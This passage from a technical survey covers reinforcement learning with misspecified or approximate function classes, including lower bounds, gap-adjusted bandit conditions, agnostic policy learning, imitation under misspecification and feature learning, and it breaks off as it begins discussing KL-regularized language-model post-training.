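The dependence on √I is much worse than the linear dependence on I for online learners or for data that cover everything. An inherent error of 0.0001 becomes 0.01 before it is multiplied by the other factors. Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general, even with two features, two steps and four actions. With only two features, the square root can't be caused by the large d behind the √d results.

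### Why the loss grows with the square root

The lower bound exploits greedy policies that change completely after a tiny change in the features. In a simplified version, every reward comes at the second step, which offers two actions, + and −. The start leads to one of two states, and the learner doesn't know which:

| State | Features of + | Features of − |
|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 1 − I/2) | (−1, 1 + I/2) |
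| x′ | (1, 1 + I/2) | (−1, 1 − I/2) |

The reward is linear in the features, with a first weight of either 1 or −1 and a second weight of 1. All the second-step data have features parallel to (0, 1), so they give no information about the first weight. A policy that picks + or − at random has average features (0, 1), so the log covers it, and its average reward is exactly 1.

A learner that maximizes the part of the reward it knows compares only the second coordinates, so it picks − in x and + in x′. If the start leads to x and the first weight is 1, it earns −1 + 1 + I/2 = I/2, which is almost nothing. The same happens in x′ when the first weight is −1. The features of the two states differ by only I, so a process with an inherent Bellman error of about I can lead to either one. This difference reverses the greedy choice, and the learner can lose almost the whole reward.

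Choosing at random solves this small problem, so the full construction adds states where choosing at random loses reward. In state ℓ, for ℓ = 1, 2, ..., up to about 1/√I, the second coordinates of the two actions are 1 + ℓI and 1 − ℓI. In the last of these states, a random choice loses about √I of known reward. The learner should therefore choose almost at random in the first states and pick the better action almost every time in the last. But neighbouring states have nearly the same features, and the learner risks a loss whenever it treats them differently. Its action probabilities must shift over about 1/√I states, so they change by about √I per state on average. Depending on the unknown reward weight, a change of that size can cause a loss of the same order.

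The algorithm that attains the √I bound adds random noise of size σ to its weights and acts greedily on the result, so that its policies change gradually. As described earlier, the backups under such a policy are linear up to an error that contains a term of order I/σ. The noise also reduces reward by an amount proportional to σ. Ignoring other factors, the sum of these two terms is smallest when σ is about √I, which makes each term about √I.

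The learner alternates between a critic and an actor. The critic solves a convex problem to find the lowest starting value of the current policy that is consistent with the log. The actor sums the critic's weights from all rounds so far and uses the noisy greedy policy for that sum. The final policy is a random choice among those from all rounds. Earlier methods of this type used softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated value. Linear completeness doesn't guarantee that backups under softmax policies are linear, so the proof needs the random weights of the noisy greedy policy.

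In the lower bound, the learner has to match a suboptimal policy. If the log covers an optimal policy, the loss might grow only linearly in I, but Golowich and Moitra leave this question open.

Some other offline bounds contain square roots of approximation errors only because they use mean squared errors. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives an example in which the log records whole episodes but only one total score for each, such as whether a patient recovered. A pessimistic learner fits the individual rewards to these totals. The learner's loss includes terms of the form √(H × C × ε²), where C measures how well the log covers the best policy and ε² is a mean squared error, so these terms are linear in ε.

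In this result, the class of value functions may be approximate, but the class of reward functions must contain the true rewards exactly. When both classes are exact, about H⁴C/η² episodes are enough, and the factor H⁴/η² is unavoidable. If the goal is success at every step of an episode rather than a high total reward, a learner can need on the order of 2^H episodes.

### When the class approximates only Q*

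Many practical offline methods estimate Q* rather than the values of particular policies. Conservative Q-Learning, for example, does this while lowering the estimated values of actions missing from the log. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that such methods need further assumptions. A learner can fail even if the log covers the optimal policy and the class has only four functions, contains Q* exactly, and satisfies completeness.

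In their example, the first action is u or v. One of them earns ½ + Δ on average and leads to a final state B, while the other earns ½ and leads to a final state A. In the final states, the log contains only action z, which earns 1 in B and 0 in A. In A, either x or y also earns 1, but the other loses 2. Both final states have an optimal value of 1, so Q* differs by only Δ between u and v. A learner that can't tell x from y should still choose z, so for this learner the right first action is worth 1 + Δ more than the wrong one.

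A very large set of intermediate states lies between the first action and the final states. The log records transitions into and out of these states separately. The learner can connect them by finding the same intermediate state in both kinds of record, which takes a number of samples on the order of the square root of the number of states. Alternatively, it can compare the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. With a trillion states and Δ = 0.001, each approach needs about a million samples. Until then, the learner can only guess between u and v, and loses about ½ on average. In longer versions of the problem, logging whole episodes doesn't remove the difficulty.

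Here the learner may know Q* almost perfectly and still be unable to choose a safe policy. How it applies pessimism can also matter. Suppose two value functions are consistent with the data:

| Candidate | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Some methods select the candidate with the lowest optimal value and act greedily on it. That candidate is f₂, so they choose y and lose 1 if f₁ is true. Choosing the action with the best worst case gives x, which loses at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues develop a rule of the second kind for sequential problems. It gives less weight to a candidate process if that process's optimal policy would expose a conflict with the value functions still under consideration.

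The paper's positive results need a condition that makes the remaining uncertainty less harmful. One is a fixed gap between the best action and the others in every state, and the guarantee weakens as the gap shrinks. Another is an objective that penalizes departures from a reference policy, for which the required sample size grows as 1/η², compared with 1/η⁴ in earlier work. The paper also gives the first sample-size guarantee for Conservative Q-Learning with function approximation. All these guarantees assume that the class contains Q* exactly.

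The table shows which approximation errors each guarantee allows. "Comparator" means the policy that the learner has to match.

| Guarantee | What the class must match | What the log must cover | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVFT | Q* | All transitions, under the stricter condition | Pointwise error in Q* |
| Amortila and colleagues, offline | Backups of its own functions | All policies | Pointwise error; loss linear in ε |
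| Tkachuk and colleagues, learning a policy | Every Q^π, with a linear class | All policies, in whole episodes | Pointwise error up to order η² |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, evaluating a policy | Every Q^π, with a linear class | All policies, in whole episodes | None in the stated theorem |
| Golowich and Moitra | Backups of linear functions | Comparator's average features | Inherent Bellman error; loss of order √I |
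| Ren and Xie | Rewards, and backups under every candidate reward | Comparator, in whole episodes | Mean squared error in values, none in rewards |
| Liu and colleagues, with completeness | Q* and backups, plus a condition such as a value gap | Optimal policy | None |

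## Guarantees that do not require small value error

Every bound so far contains a multiple of some approximation error, so it becomes useless when that error is large. But a learner with a large error still acts optimally if it ranks the best action first, as value iteration did for the machine after three rounds. Some guarantees therefore require accuracy only where it affects the ranking. Others put no condition on value functions and compare the learner with the best policy in a given class, or with an expert that the class can only approximate.

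### Errors that shrink near the best action

In a misspecified linear bandit, the worst-case regret of order ε√d per round arises because a pointwise bound allows the same error at every action, including the best ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, instead let the permitted error grow with how bad the action is. Let r* be the highest reward. Their condition is that some linear function f satisfies, for every action a,

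|f(a) − r(a)| ≤ ρ × (r* − r(a)),

with ρ below 1. If ρ = 0.1 and r* = 1, the prediction for an action worth 0.2 may be off by 0.08, but the prediction for an action worth 0.99 may be off by only 0.001. At the best action f must be exact. For every other action the error is smaller than the gap to r*, so f stays below r* there and has the same best action as the true rewards.

The proof of low regret bounds the cost of misspecification by the regret itself. Let gₜ = r* − r(aₜ) be the loss in round t. Since f is exact at the best action a* and off by at most ρgₜ at aₜ,

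gₜ ≤ f(a*) − f(aₜ) + ρgₜ, and therefore gₜ ≤ [f(a*) − f(aₜ)]/(1−ρ).

The bracketed term is the loss in an exactly linear problem, and LinUCB controls this loss through the widths of its confidence set. The regret over T rounds is then of order d√T/(1−ρ), up to logarithmic factors, with no term proportional to T.

This argument works only if f stays in the confidence set. Under a pointwise bound, the learner had to widen the set by √k × ε after k rounds. Here each deviation is at most ρ times that round's loss, so the deviations shrink as the learner improves. They increase the squared radius by a fraction of order ρ²d² log T. If this fraction is below one half, enlarging the radius by a constant factor is enough to keep f in the set. If ρ is too large, the same proof would need a radius that grows exponentially with time.

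For LinUCB, ρ must therefore be below about 1/(8d√log T). Liu and colleagues point out that 1/√log T is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, and infer that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of misspecification in most practical cases. But 0.19 leaves out the factor 1/(8d), and with ten features the limit after a trillion rounds is about 0.0025.

A second algorithm, phased elimination, allows ρ up to 1/(16√d), or about 0.02 for ten features, no matter how long it runs. In each batch it samples the remaining actions according to an optimal design, fits a linear function, and discards actions whose predictions fall too far below the best. The fit can multiply the largest error among the remaining actions by √(2d). But the remaining actions get closer to optimal with every batch, so their permitted errors shrink. With A actions, the regret is of order √(dT log(AT)). If a fixed gap separates the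 best action from the rest, the regret grows like log T.

For any fixed ρ, the number of queries a learner may need still grows exponentially with the dimension d, because the hidden-action problem satisfies the gap-adjusted condition with ρ = ε/η. Its linear function is exact at the rewarded action and off by at most ε at the others, which all have a gap of η.

The √T regret guarantee requires features that represent the best action's reward exactly, and the designer has to supply them without knowing which action is best. An error of 0.01 at that action violates the condition for every ρ. Liu and colleagues mention concurrent work that extends the idea to reinforcement learning by treating the deviations as corrupted rewards.

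### When every dataset gives the right ranking

In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2023) define the robust observation region as the set of rewards for which a least-squares fit ranks the best action first, whatever mix of actions the data contain. The fitted values need not be accurate, even for the best action.

A finite test shows whether given rewards lie in the region. With d features, for any d actions whose features are linearly independent, a unique set of weights fits their rewards exactly. Every weighted least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact fits. If each exact fit ranks the best action first, so does every weighted average of them.

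For example, suppose a doctor can give no drug, a half dose or a full dose, with average benefits of 0, 0.9 and 1. The learner models the benefit as a straight line in the dose, using two features. The best line is off by 0.2 at all three doses, twice the gap between the two best actions. The table shows the predictions for no drug, half dose and full dose. In its last column, the benefits of the half dose and the full dose are swapped.

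| Doses in the data | True benefits 0, 0.9, 1 | True benefits 0, 1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None and half | 0, 0.9, 1.8 | 0, 1, 2 |
| None and full | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.45, 0.9 |
| Half and full | 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 1.1, 1, 0.9 |
| All three equally | 0.13, 0.63, 1.13 | 0.18, 0.63, 1.08 |

With the original benefits, the full dose has the highest prediction in every row, even though some predictions are off by as much as 0.8. The full dose also ranks first for any other benefit that rises with the dose, whatever the shape of the curve or the number of doses, because the line fitted to any two doses then slopes upward. A designer who knows only the direction of the effect can therefore rely on the linear fit to find the best dose. The gap-adjusted condition would require ρ = 2/3 here, but the limit for phased elimination with two features is 0.044.

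With the swapped benefits, a straight line fitted to data from the half and full doses predicts that giving no drug is best. No straight line has its highest value only at the half dose, so a learner that picks the dose with the highest fitted value loses at least 0.1 per round, except possibly when doses tie.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that ε-greedy has regret of order √T when the rewards are inside the region. ε-greedy tries a random action with some probability, which they set to 1/√t in round t, and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction. This gives at most about 200 random tries in 10,000 rounds. Noise may at first put the observed averages outside the region, but once they settle inside it, the greedy choice is always correct. Unmodified LinUCB has regret of order d√T under a similar condition.

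Neither bound contains the misspecification error, but learning takes longer when the rewards lie close to the edge of the region. In the dose example, errors of just over 0.05 in the two highest averages can reverse their order. The guarantee also depends on a property of the unknown rewards that the designer can't check without outside knowledge, such as the direction of a drug's effect.

The result extends to contextual bandits if, for any mix of contexts and actions in the data, the fit ranks the best action first in every context. For fitted Q-iteration on data from a fixed policy, Banerjee and Gopalan require that whenever the next step's weights rank the optimal action first in every state, the weights fitted to the resulting targets do so too. The greedy policy is then optimal with high probability after enough episodes, even if the value error is very large.

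For linear classes, this condition is much more restrictive than it looks. Multiplying the next step's weights by a tiny positive number doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the condition must also hold when future value counts for almost nothing. A fit to the immediate rewards alone must therefore not favour a suboptimal action. The machine example violates this requirement over long episodes, even with the two features that represent all its values exactly, because running it hard earns more immediately but running it gently earns more in the long run. The theorem therefore excludes most problems in which the learner must give up immediate reward to gain more later.

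### Competing with the best policy in a class

Agnostic policy learning changes the benchmark. The learner receives a class Π of policies and must return a policy π̂ whose value satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ max over π in Π of V(π) − η,

where V(π) is the expected return from the starting state. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as the weakest form of function approximation, since Π need not contain an optimal policy.

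A designer can turn any class of value functions into such a policy class by replacing each function with its greedy policy. Several functions may share a greedy policy, so Π has at most as many members as the original class. In the dose example, infinitely many lines give only two policies, full dose and no drug, if we ignore ties. If some function is within ε of Q*, the greedy bound implies that an agnostic learner loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) + η. This bound has no factor of √d and doesn't require completeness. When ε is large, the learner still matches the best greedy policy in Π, which may be much better than the bound implies.

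The earlier lower bounds imply that such a strong guarantee must sometimes require a very large number of episodes. The learner can test every policy separately, but this takes a number of episodes proportional to |Π|, whereas supervised learning needs only log |Π|. Alternatively, it can choose all its actions at random and evaluate each policy on the episodes in which every action matches the policy's choice. With two actions and 20 steps, only about one episode in a million matches a given policy.

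Li introduces spanning capacity, which determines when a learner can do better. Roughly, it is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can reach at any one step of a deterministic process. It never exceeds |Π| or A^H, where A is the number of actions, and it can be far smaller than both. For example, suppose each policy takes a default action everywhere except in one state of its own. With a million states there are a million policies, but each leaves the default path at most once. At any step of a 20-step episode, the policies can together reach at most 21 pairs.

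How far spanning capacity settles the matter depends on the learner's access to the process:

- With a generative model, it characterizes the number of samples needed in the worst case. The same holds for a weaker simulator that can only return to states the learner has already visited.
- In online learning, a small spanning capacity is necessary but not sufficient. Li shows that it becomes sufficient with an additional "sunflower" property. Roughly, each policy must agree with one of a few core policies until it reaches a small set of states of its own. The exact requirement for online learning is an open problem.

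An agnostic learner loses some of the help that value functions give with exploration. Li constructs a problem where some data distribution covers every policy well (constant coverability), but any agnostic learner still needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon. Value-based methods can exploit good coverability if their own assumptions about the function class hold.

The benchmark may also be poor. With the machine's one-feature class and ties broken in favour of running it hard, the only greedy policy is the worst policy, so every policy does at least as well as the benchmark.

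### When local improvement is enough

Practical methods usually improve one policy step by step rather than search a whole policy class, so they can end at a policy that no small change improves. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) studies a condition that limits how bad such a policy can be.

Let G(π, π̃) be the rate at which the value rises when π starts to shift its action probabilities towards those of another policy π̃. It equals

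G(π, π̃) = 1/(1−γ) × the average of Q^π(s, π̃) − V^π(s) over the states s that π visits,

where Q^π(s, π̃) is the value of letting π̃ choose one action in s and following π afterwards. The class satisfies variational gradient dominance if, for every π in Π,

(best value in Π) − V(π) ≤ ν × [max over π̃ in Π of G(π, π̃)] + ε₀.

A policy far below the best in the class must therefore have a clear direction of improvement within the class. The constant ε₀ allows for local optima.

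Suppose each policy runs the machine hard with some fixed probability. For the policy that always runs hard, switching to gentle running gains 0.167 per working step. The machine works for 1.67 discounted steps, so G is about 0.28. This policy is 0.83 below the optimum, so with ε₀ = 0 the condition requires ν = 3, which is also large enough for every other policy in the class. If the operator must run the machine hard at least a fifth of the time, the class no longer contains the optimal policy, but the condition still holds with ν of about 2.1.

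Gradient dominance replaces two stronger assumptions that together imply it. The first is that Π is closed under policy improvement, which is a form of completeness for policies. The second is coverage, which limits how much more often the best policy visits a state than the learner starts there. The advantage of the best policy over π is a sum of one-step gains in the states that the best policy visits. If π visits each of those states at least 1/D times as often as the best policy does, improving π in every state has a first-order gain of at least 1/D of that advantage, so ν = D is enough. For the machine, D is also 3, because it works a third of the time under hard running and always under gentle running.

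Gradient dominance does not solve exploration. Suppose a learner can stop for a reward of 0.5 or continue to a second state, where action x earns 1 and action y earns nothing. Consider a policy that stops, but would choose y if it continued. Continuing would earn nothing under this policy, and changing the choice in the second state has no effect because the policy never reaches that state. No first-order change helps, although the policy earns 0.5 less than the best one, ignoring discounting. No finite ν can account for this gap, so ε₀ must be at least 0.5.

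For conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002, the condition gives a faster rate than their original analysis. In each round, the algorithm finds the policy in Π with the largest first-order gain and mixes a little of it into the current policy. Sherman and colleagues recognize this as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method from optimization and choose the mixing weights accordingly. After K rounds, the policy falls short of the best in the class by at most

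8(2ν² + 1)/((1−γ)³K) + 2νe + ε₀,

where e is the error in each round's search. The first term shrinks like 1/K, compared with 1/√K in the original analysis. The constants are still large. For the machine, the first term is 19,000/K, so bringing it down to 0.1 takes 190,000 rounds.

Conservative policy iteration also has to store every policy it has mixed in, which is impractical when each one is a large neural network. Sherman and colleagues propose Steepest Descent Policy Optimization, which needs at most two networks in memory. Each update maximizes the estimated first-order gain minus a penalty for changing the action probabilities in visited states. Its guarantee has a slower rate, 1/K^(2/3), and a search-error term proportional to √e. The guarantee also requires Π to be convex, meaning that averaging the action probabilities of two policies in the class always gives another policy in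 the class. Classes of neural networks with a fixed shape generally aren't convex in this sense. The sample size depends on the complexity of the policy class and the number of actions, but not on the number of states.

Gradient dominance can be partly measured, unlike completeness. Sherman and colleagues estimated ν while training on two classic control tasks, Cartpole and Acrobot, and on simplified versions of the video games Space Invaders and Breakout, with ten runs each. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. But they cover only the policies encountered during training, and they measure the shortfall from the best value reached in the same run. A run that ends in a poor local optimum can therefore have a small ν, with the loss counted in ε₀ instead. The algorithm always reached the global optimum in the two control tasks, but local optima affected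 the runs on the games.

### Imitating an expert outside the class

A learner with recordings of an expert can copy the expert's actions instead of estimating values. Language models learn from text this way. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the expert is whatever process produced the text. Next-token prediction selects the model that gives the highest total log-probability to the recorded tokens. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when no model in the class matches the expert.

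They compare whole sequences using the squared Hellinger distance, D² = Σ(√p − √q)², where p and q are the probabilities that the expert and the model give to a sequence, and the sum runs over all sequences. If each sequence receives a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the expert's. When the class contains the expert, next-token prediction on n sequences attains D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the sequence length H. Under misspecification, the goal is

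D²(learned model) ≤ approximation factor × D²(best model in the class) + statistical term.

For next-token prediction, the approximation factor grows with H. In an example adapted from the paper, the expert answers one rare prompt (0.1% of the data) with a hundred b's and every other prompt with a hundred a's. The class has two models, M and N, which are correct except for the mistakes in the table.

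| Model | Mistake | Wrong sequences | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Gives each b only probability 0.1 on the rare prompt | 0.1% | 0.23 |
| N | Gets the first token wrong a fifth of the time on 23% of prompts | 4.6% | 0.05 |

Next-token prediction selects N, which produces 46 times as many wrong sequences as M, and more data doesn't change the choice. The log loss adds up over tokens, so M's failure on a rare prompt counts a hundred times, although it makes only one sequence wrong.

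In general, if the expert never gives a token more than W times the probability that a model gives it, the approximation factor is at most of order H log W/δ. Without such a limit, the factor can be infinite. Rohatgi and colleagues remove the 1/δ by training several models on separate parts of the data and comparing them on the rest. They replace log W with log(Hn) by mixing a little of the expert's probability into each model's prediction during training. This second change suits training a small model to copy a larger one, because the larger model's probabilities are available.

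The factor H remains, and no method that fits each token position with its own loss can avoid it in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses model classes that have separate parameters for each position and whose best model has a squared distance of only 2^(−H) from the expert. It therefore does not settle whether the factor is also unavoidable under larger misspecification.

A method that judges whole sequences does much better. The ρ-estimator, which Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and Mathieu Sart developed for general statistical estimation, compares each model with its strongest rival:

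minimize over π: max over π′ of Σ τ( π(sequence)/π′(sequence) ), with τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1)/(√(1/x) + 1).

The function τ lies between −1 and 1, so one badly predicted sequence can add at most 1 to the score. When we compare M with N, the rare prompt adds 0.001 × 1 on average, while the prompts on which N makes mistakes add 0.23 × (−0.056), or about −0.013. The total is negative, so the estimator selects M over N. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the estimator's approximation factor is a constant independent of H. If the best model has D = 0.01 and sequences have 1,000 tokens, a factor of 1 keeps D at 0.01, while a factor of 1,000 allows D to reach about 0.32.

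The estimator is hard to compute because it has to solve a minimization and a maximization together, over products of H probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues study how much of this difficulty is unavoidable for autoregressive linear models, which compute token probabilities from weighted sums of fixed features. Next-token prediction is efficient for these models, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can attain a constant approximation factor, or even one that grows as slowly as e^((log H)^0.99). The assumption is that learning parities with noise is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can identify a hidden subset of bits from examples of its parity when some of those parities are wrong. This result does not rule out a factor such as √H.

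When there are only two possible tokens, the learner can use more computing time to improve accuracy by applying a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to blocks of K tokens. This lowers the factor from order H to order H/K. The running time is polynomial for fixed K, but the exponent grows with K. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, blocks of ten and a tolerance of 0.01, the sample bound exceeds 10⁸⁰, even if every unspecified constant is 1.

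## Practical settings that justify an approximate class

A guarantee whose error bound contains a multiple of ε is useful only if there is reason to expect ε to be small. The most common reason is that the value function changes slowly with the state and action, so a fine grid or a large enough neural network can approximate it. A designer who can't rely on this smoothness can train features to fit Bellman backups, or test a trained value function on new data.

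### Grids

Suppose the action in a one-step problem is a number between 0 and 1, such as a valve setting, and changing it by t changes the reward by at most t. A designer divides the interval into 100 cells of width 0.01 and gives each cell a feature that is 1 inside the cell and 0 elsewhere. A linear function of these features has one value per cell. The reward varies by at most 0.01 within a cell, so setting that value to the midpoint of the reward's range in the cell gives an error of at most 0.005. The designer therefore knows that ε is at most 0.005 before collecting any data.

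The learner takes one noiseless reading in each cell and uses it for the whole cell, so every estimate is within 0.01 of the true reward. If it picks an arbitrary action in the cell with the highest reading, it loses at most 0.02, because the reading in the best action's cell may be up to 0.01 too low and the chosen action may earn up to 0.01 less than its cell's reading. Repeating the exact action that gave the highest reading avoids the second loss.

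For the same features, the general guarantee of Lattimore and colleagues, 2ε(1 + √(2d)), is 0.151. It allows for extrapolation errors, which can't arise here because each prediction depends on a single reading, so λ_q(Φ) is 1.

In D dimensions, suppose the reward changes by at most t when no coordinate changes by more than t. A grid with m intervals per side has m^D cells, and ε is at most 1/(2m). The loss is still at most 2/m, or 0.02 for m = 100. But the number of readings rises from 100 to 10,000 in two dimensions, a million in three and 10¹² in six. The product that drives the general guarantee is

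ε√d = ½ × m^(D/2 − 1).

In one dimension, this quantity shrinks as the grid gets finer. In two dimensions it is ½ for every m, and the guarantee never falls below √2, which is uninformative because rewards on the unit square differ by at most 1. In three or more dimensions the quantity grows with m. The direct argument shows that the loss falls like 1/m in any dimension, so refining the grid is worthwhile even when d and ε alone give no reason to do it.

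In a sequential problem, Q* must vary little within each cell. Rewards that change slowly across states don't guarantee this, because two nearby states can have very different futures, like two balls on either side of a ridge. If Q* varies by at most 2ε within each cell, fitted Q-iteration converges when it averages the targets in each cell, and the earlier bounds for grouped states apply.

Approximate completeness depends on the transitions. If an action always moves the state by half a cell, the backup of a function that jumps at a cell boundary jumps in the middle of a cell. The best constant on that cell is off by half the discounted jump, and a finer grid doesn't reduce this error. Random transitions can smooth out the jump. If changing the state or action by t changes the next-state distribution by at most L × t in total variation, the backup of a function with range M varies by at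 most (1 + γLM)w within a cell of width w. With L = 2, M = 10, γ = 0.9 and w = 0.01, this bound is 0.19, so the inherent Bellman error is at most half that, 0.095.

Smoothness is usually an assumption about the process, but it is provable when the state is hidden and the learner sees only noisy observations. The learner can then work with its belief b, the probability of each hidden state given the history so far. A fixed plan for reacting to future observations is worth the average of its values in the hidden states, weighted by b, so a small change in b has little effect. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, build on a 2007 result of this kind:

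|V*(b) − V*(b′)| ≤ R_max/(1−γ) × ‖b − b′‖₁,

where R_max is the largest reward and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. If the only hidden fact is whether a machine has a fault, the belief is one number p, and ‖b − b′‖₁ is 2|p − p′|. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, V* has slope at most 20, so a grid of 1,000 cells has ε = 0.01. By contrast, two actions and two observations produce about 10¹² different histories in 20 steps. The number of cells doesn't depend on the length of the history, although it grows exponentially with the number of hidden states.

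This bound covers only the optimal value function. Zhu and Lu study how to evaluate a given policy from logged data, and they must assume that the policy's action probabilities and its value also change slowly with the belief. The constants in these assumptions can be exponentially large in the worst case. Zhu and Lu argue that policies with such constants are usually poor, but even a sensible rule such as "repair when a fault is more than 30% likely" changes abruptly at its threshold.

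### Neural networks and smooth value functions

A neural network can exploit more smoothness than a grid can. Theorists describe smoothness by a number α. Roughly, α = 1 means that the function has a bounded slope, and α = 2 means that the slope itself also changes at a bounded rate. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) derive the smoothness of Q* from the process in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*. Let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability density of the next state. Then

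Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ∫ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ds′.

In the Bellman equation's integral over next states, only the transition density depends on s and a. If the density and the reward distribution have smoothness α in s and a, so does Q*, even though the maximum over actions may give V* sharp corners.

If states and actions together have D coordinates, a suitable network with N nonzero weights approximates such a Q* with a largest error of about N^(−α/D), up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore takes 2^(D/α) times as many weights. For α = 2, this factor is 4 with four coordinates and about 1,000 with twenty. For α = 1, the rate is the same as for a grid. If the states are 10,000-pixel camera images, the rate gives no useful bound unless the images have simpler structure that the analysis could use.

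Since a small distance to Q* isn't enough for fitted Q-iteration, Chen and colleagues use a different method. They first train diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise, to imitate the rewards and next states in the logged data. For each recorded state and action, they draw many next states from the trained model, average over them to estimate the backup, and minimize the squared Bellman residual over the network class. The trained model replaces the simulator in Baird's two-sample proposal. With m draws per pair, the variance from random next states shrinks like 1/m. The approximation term in the resulting bound contains only the distance from the class to Q*.

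Chen and colleagues emphasize that they don't assume completeness, but their smoothness assumption nearly implies it. Replacing V* in the integral with the next-state maximum of any bounded function f shows that T f is as smooth as Q*, so the same networks approximate every backup at the same rate. With deterministic transitions, Q* can be smooth even if T f is not smooth for some bounded f. But the next state then has no density, so the guarantee for the diffusion models no longer applies.

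The analysis of the diffusion models also requires the density to exceed some positive constant everywhere, so that every region of the state space is reachable from every other in one step. Most physical systems violate this condition. For example, a vehicle can't cross a city in one step. For α = 2, the analysis also requires the density to have bounded derivatives up to order 16 in the current state and action.

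The coverage constant C multiplies the approximation error, as in other offline bounds. With γ = 0.9 and C = 25, the analysis allows a value error of up to about 269ε, even with unlimited data. C may also grow when actions are continuous. Chen and colleagues compare the data with a policy that picks uniformly among actions within δ of the best, and their rates assume that C stays bounded as δ shrinks. If the value falls off as the square of the distance from a single best action, the actions within δ = 0.0001 of the best occupy only 2% of a unit range. Data with uniformly random actions then give a C of about 50 or more, and C keeps rising as δ shrinks.

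For a pendulum with three state measurements, one action coordinate and α = 2, the upper bound on the value error shrinks like n^(−2/11), where n is the total sample size, so halving it takes about 45 times as much data. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound, and halving that takes 16 times as much data. The upper bound assumes independent samples, an exact maximum over continuous actions and a perfectly trained value network.

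### Features trained for a low inherent Bellman error

A designer can also train features to make the inherent Bellman error small, rather than deriving a small error from the process. Minimizing this error directly is hard because the features must work for the worst function in a class that the features themselves define. *Spectral Bellman Method* (Nabati, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaces this minimization with a problem similar to factoring a matrix.

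Imagine a table with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each weight vector θ. Each entry is the backup (T Q_θ)(s, a) of the function Q_θ = φ·θ. If the inherent Bellman error is zero, each column is a weighted sum of the d features, so the table has rank at most d. A singular value decomposition, which factors a table into its main patterns, would then recover suitable features. The full table is far too large to compute, and it changes whenever the features change. Nabati and colleagues therefore alternate between two networks, as in the power method for finding singular vectors. The first network outputs the features φ(s, a). The second outputs θ̃(θ), the weights that should represent the backup of Q_θ. The loss for the features is the average of

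φᵀΛφ − 2 (T Q_θ)(s, a) × φ·θ̃(θ),

where Λ is a running average of θ̃θ̃ᵀ from earlier rounds. The loss for θ̃ has the same form with the roles exchanged. Ordinary squared error would use θ̃θ̃ᵀ from a single draw of θ in place of Λ, which is noisier. A further penalty keeps the features uncorrelated with one another.

The learned features also guide exploration through Thompson sampling. Before each run, the learner adds random noise to its weights, with more noise in feature directions that are rare in its data, and then acts greedily.

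Nabati and colleagues added the method to DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, and to R2D2, a stronger agent with memory. They trained each version on 55 Atari games for 100 million steps, with ten random seeds. The table shows mean scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The last column covers nine games that are hard to explore.

| Agent | Features trained by | Exploration | All games | Hard-exploration games |
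|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Q-learning loss | ε-greedy | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| DQN | Q-learning loss | Thompson | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| DQN | Squared error on backups | Thompson | 1.82 | 0.37 |
| DQN | Spectral loss | ε-greedy | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| DQN | Spectral loss | Thompson | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| R2D2 | Its own loss | Standard | 3.21 | 0.40 |
| R2D2 | Spectral loss | ε-greedy | 3.30 | 0.45 |
| R2D2 | Spectral loss | Thompson | 3.53 | 0.61 |

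For DQN, the spectral features and Thompson sampling help more together than separately. The features add 0.18 to the mean score under ε-greedy exploration and 0.50 under Thompson sampling. For R2D2, the features alone add 0.09, which is smaller than the reported uncertainty of more than 0.2 in each score. Removing the penalty on correlated features lowers the best DQN score only from 2.23 to 2.11. The method takes about 20% more computing time, and it does worse than plain DQN in games such as Breakout that penalize a single imprecise move.

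These scores are only indirect evidence about the inherent Bellman error, because the main experiments don't measure it. The loss averages over recorded state-action pairs and over weights drawn close to the current ones, with a variance of 0.01 that Nabati and colleagues found by search and describe as crucial. A small loss would mean that the class nearly contains the backups of functions like the current estimate, on states like those already seen, but a small inherent Bellman error requires this for every function in the class and every state-action pair. The regret bound for ELEANOR also assumes features fixed in advance, but these change during training. The derivation covers only zero error, and the paper leaves small positive error to future work.

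### Rewards in language-model post-training

Developers often adjust a trained language model to earn higher scores from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. To keep the adjusted model π close to the original model π_ref, they subtract a penalty. For a prompt x and a response a, the objective is

J(π) = E[ R(x, a) ] − (1/η) × E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ].

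KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) over responses from π. A larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy π* makes the probability of each response proportional to

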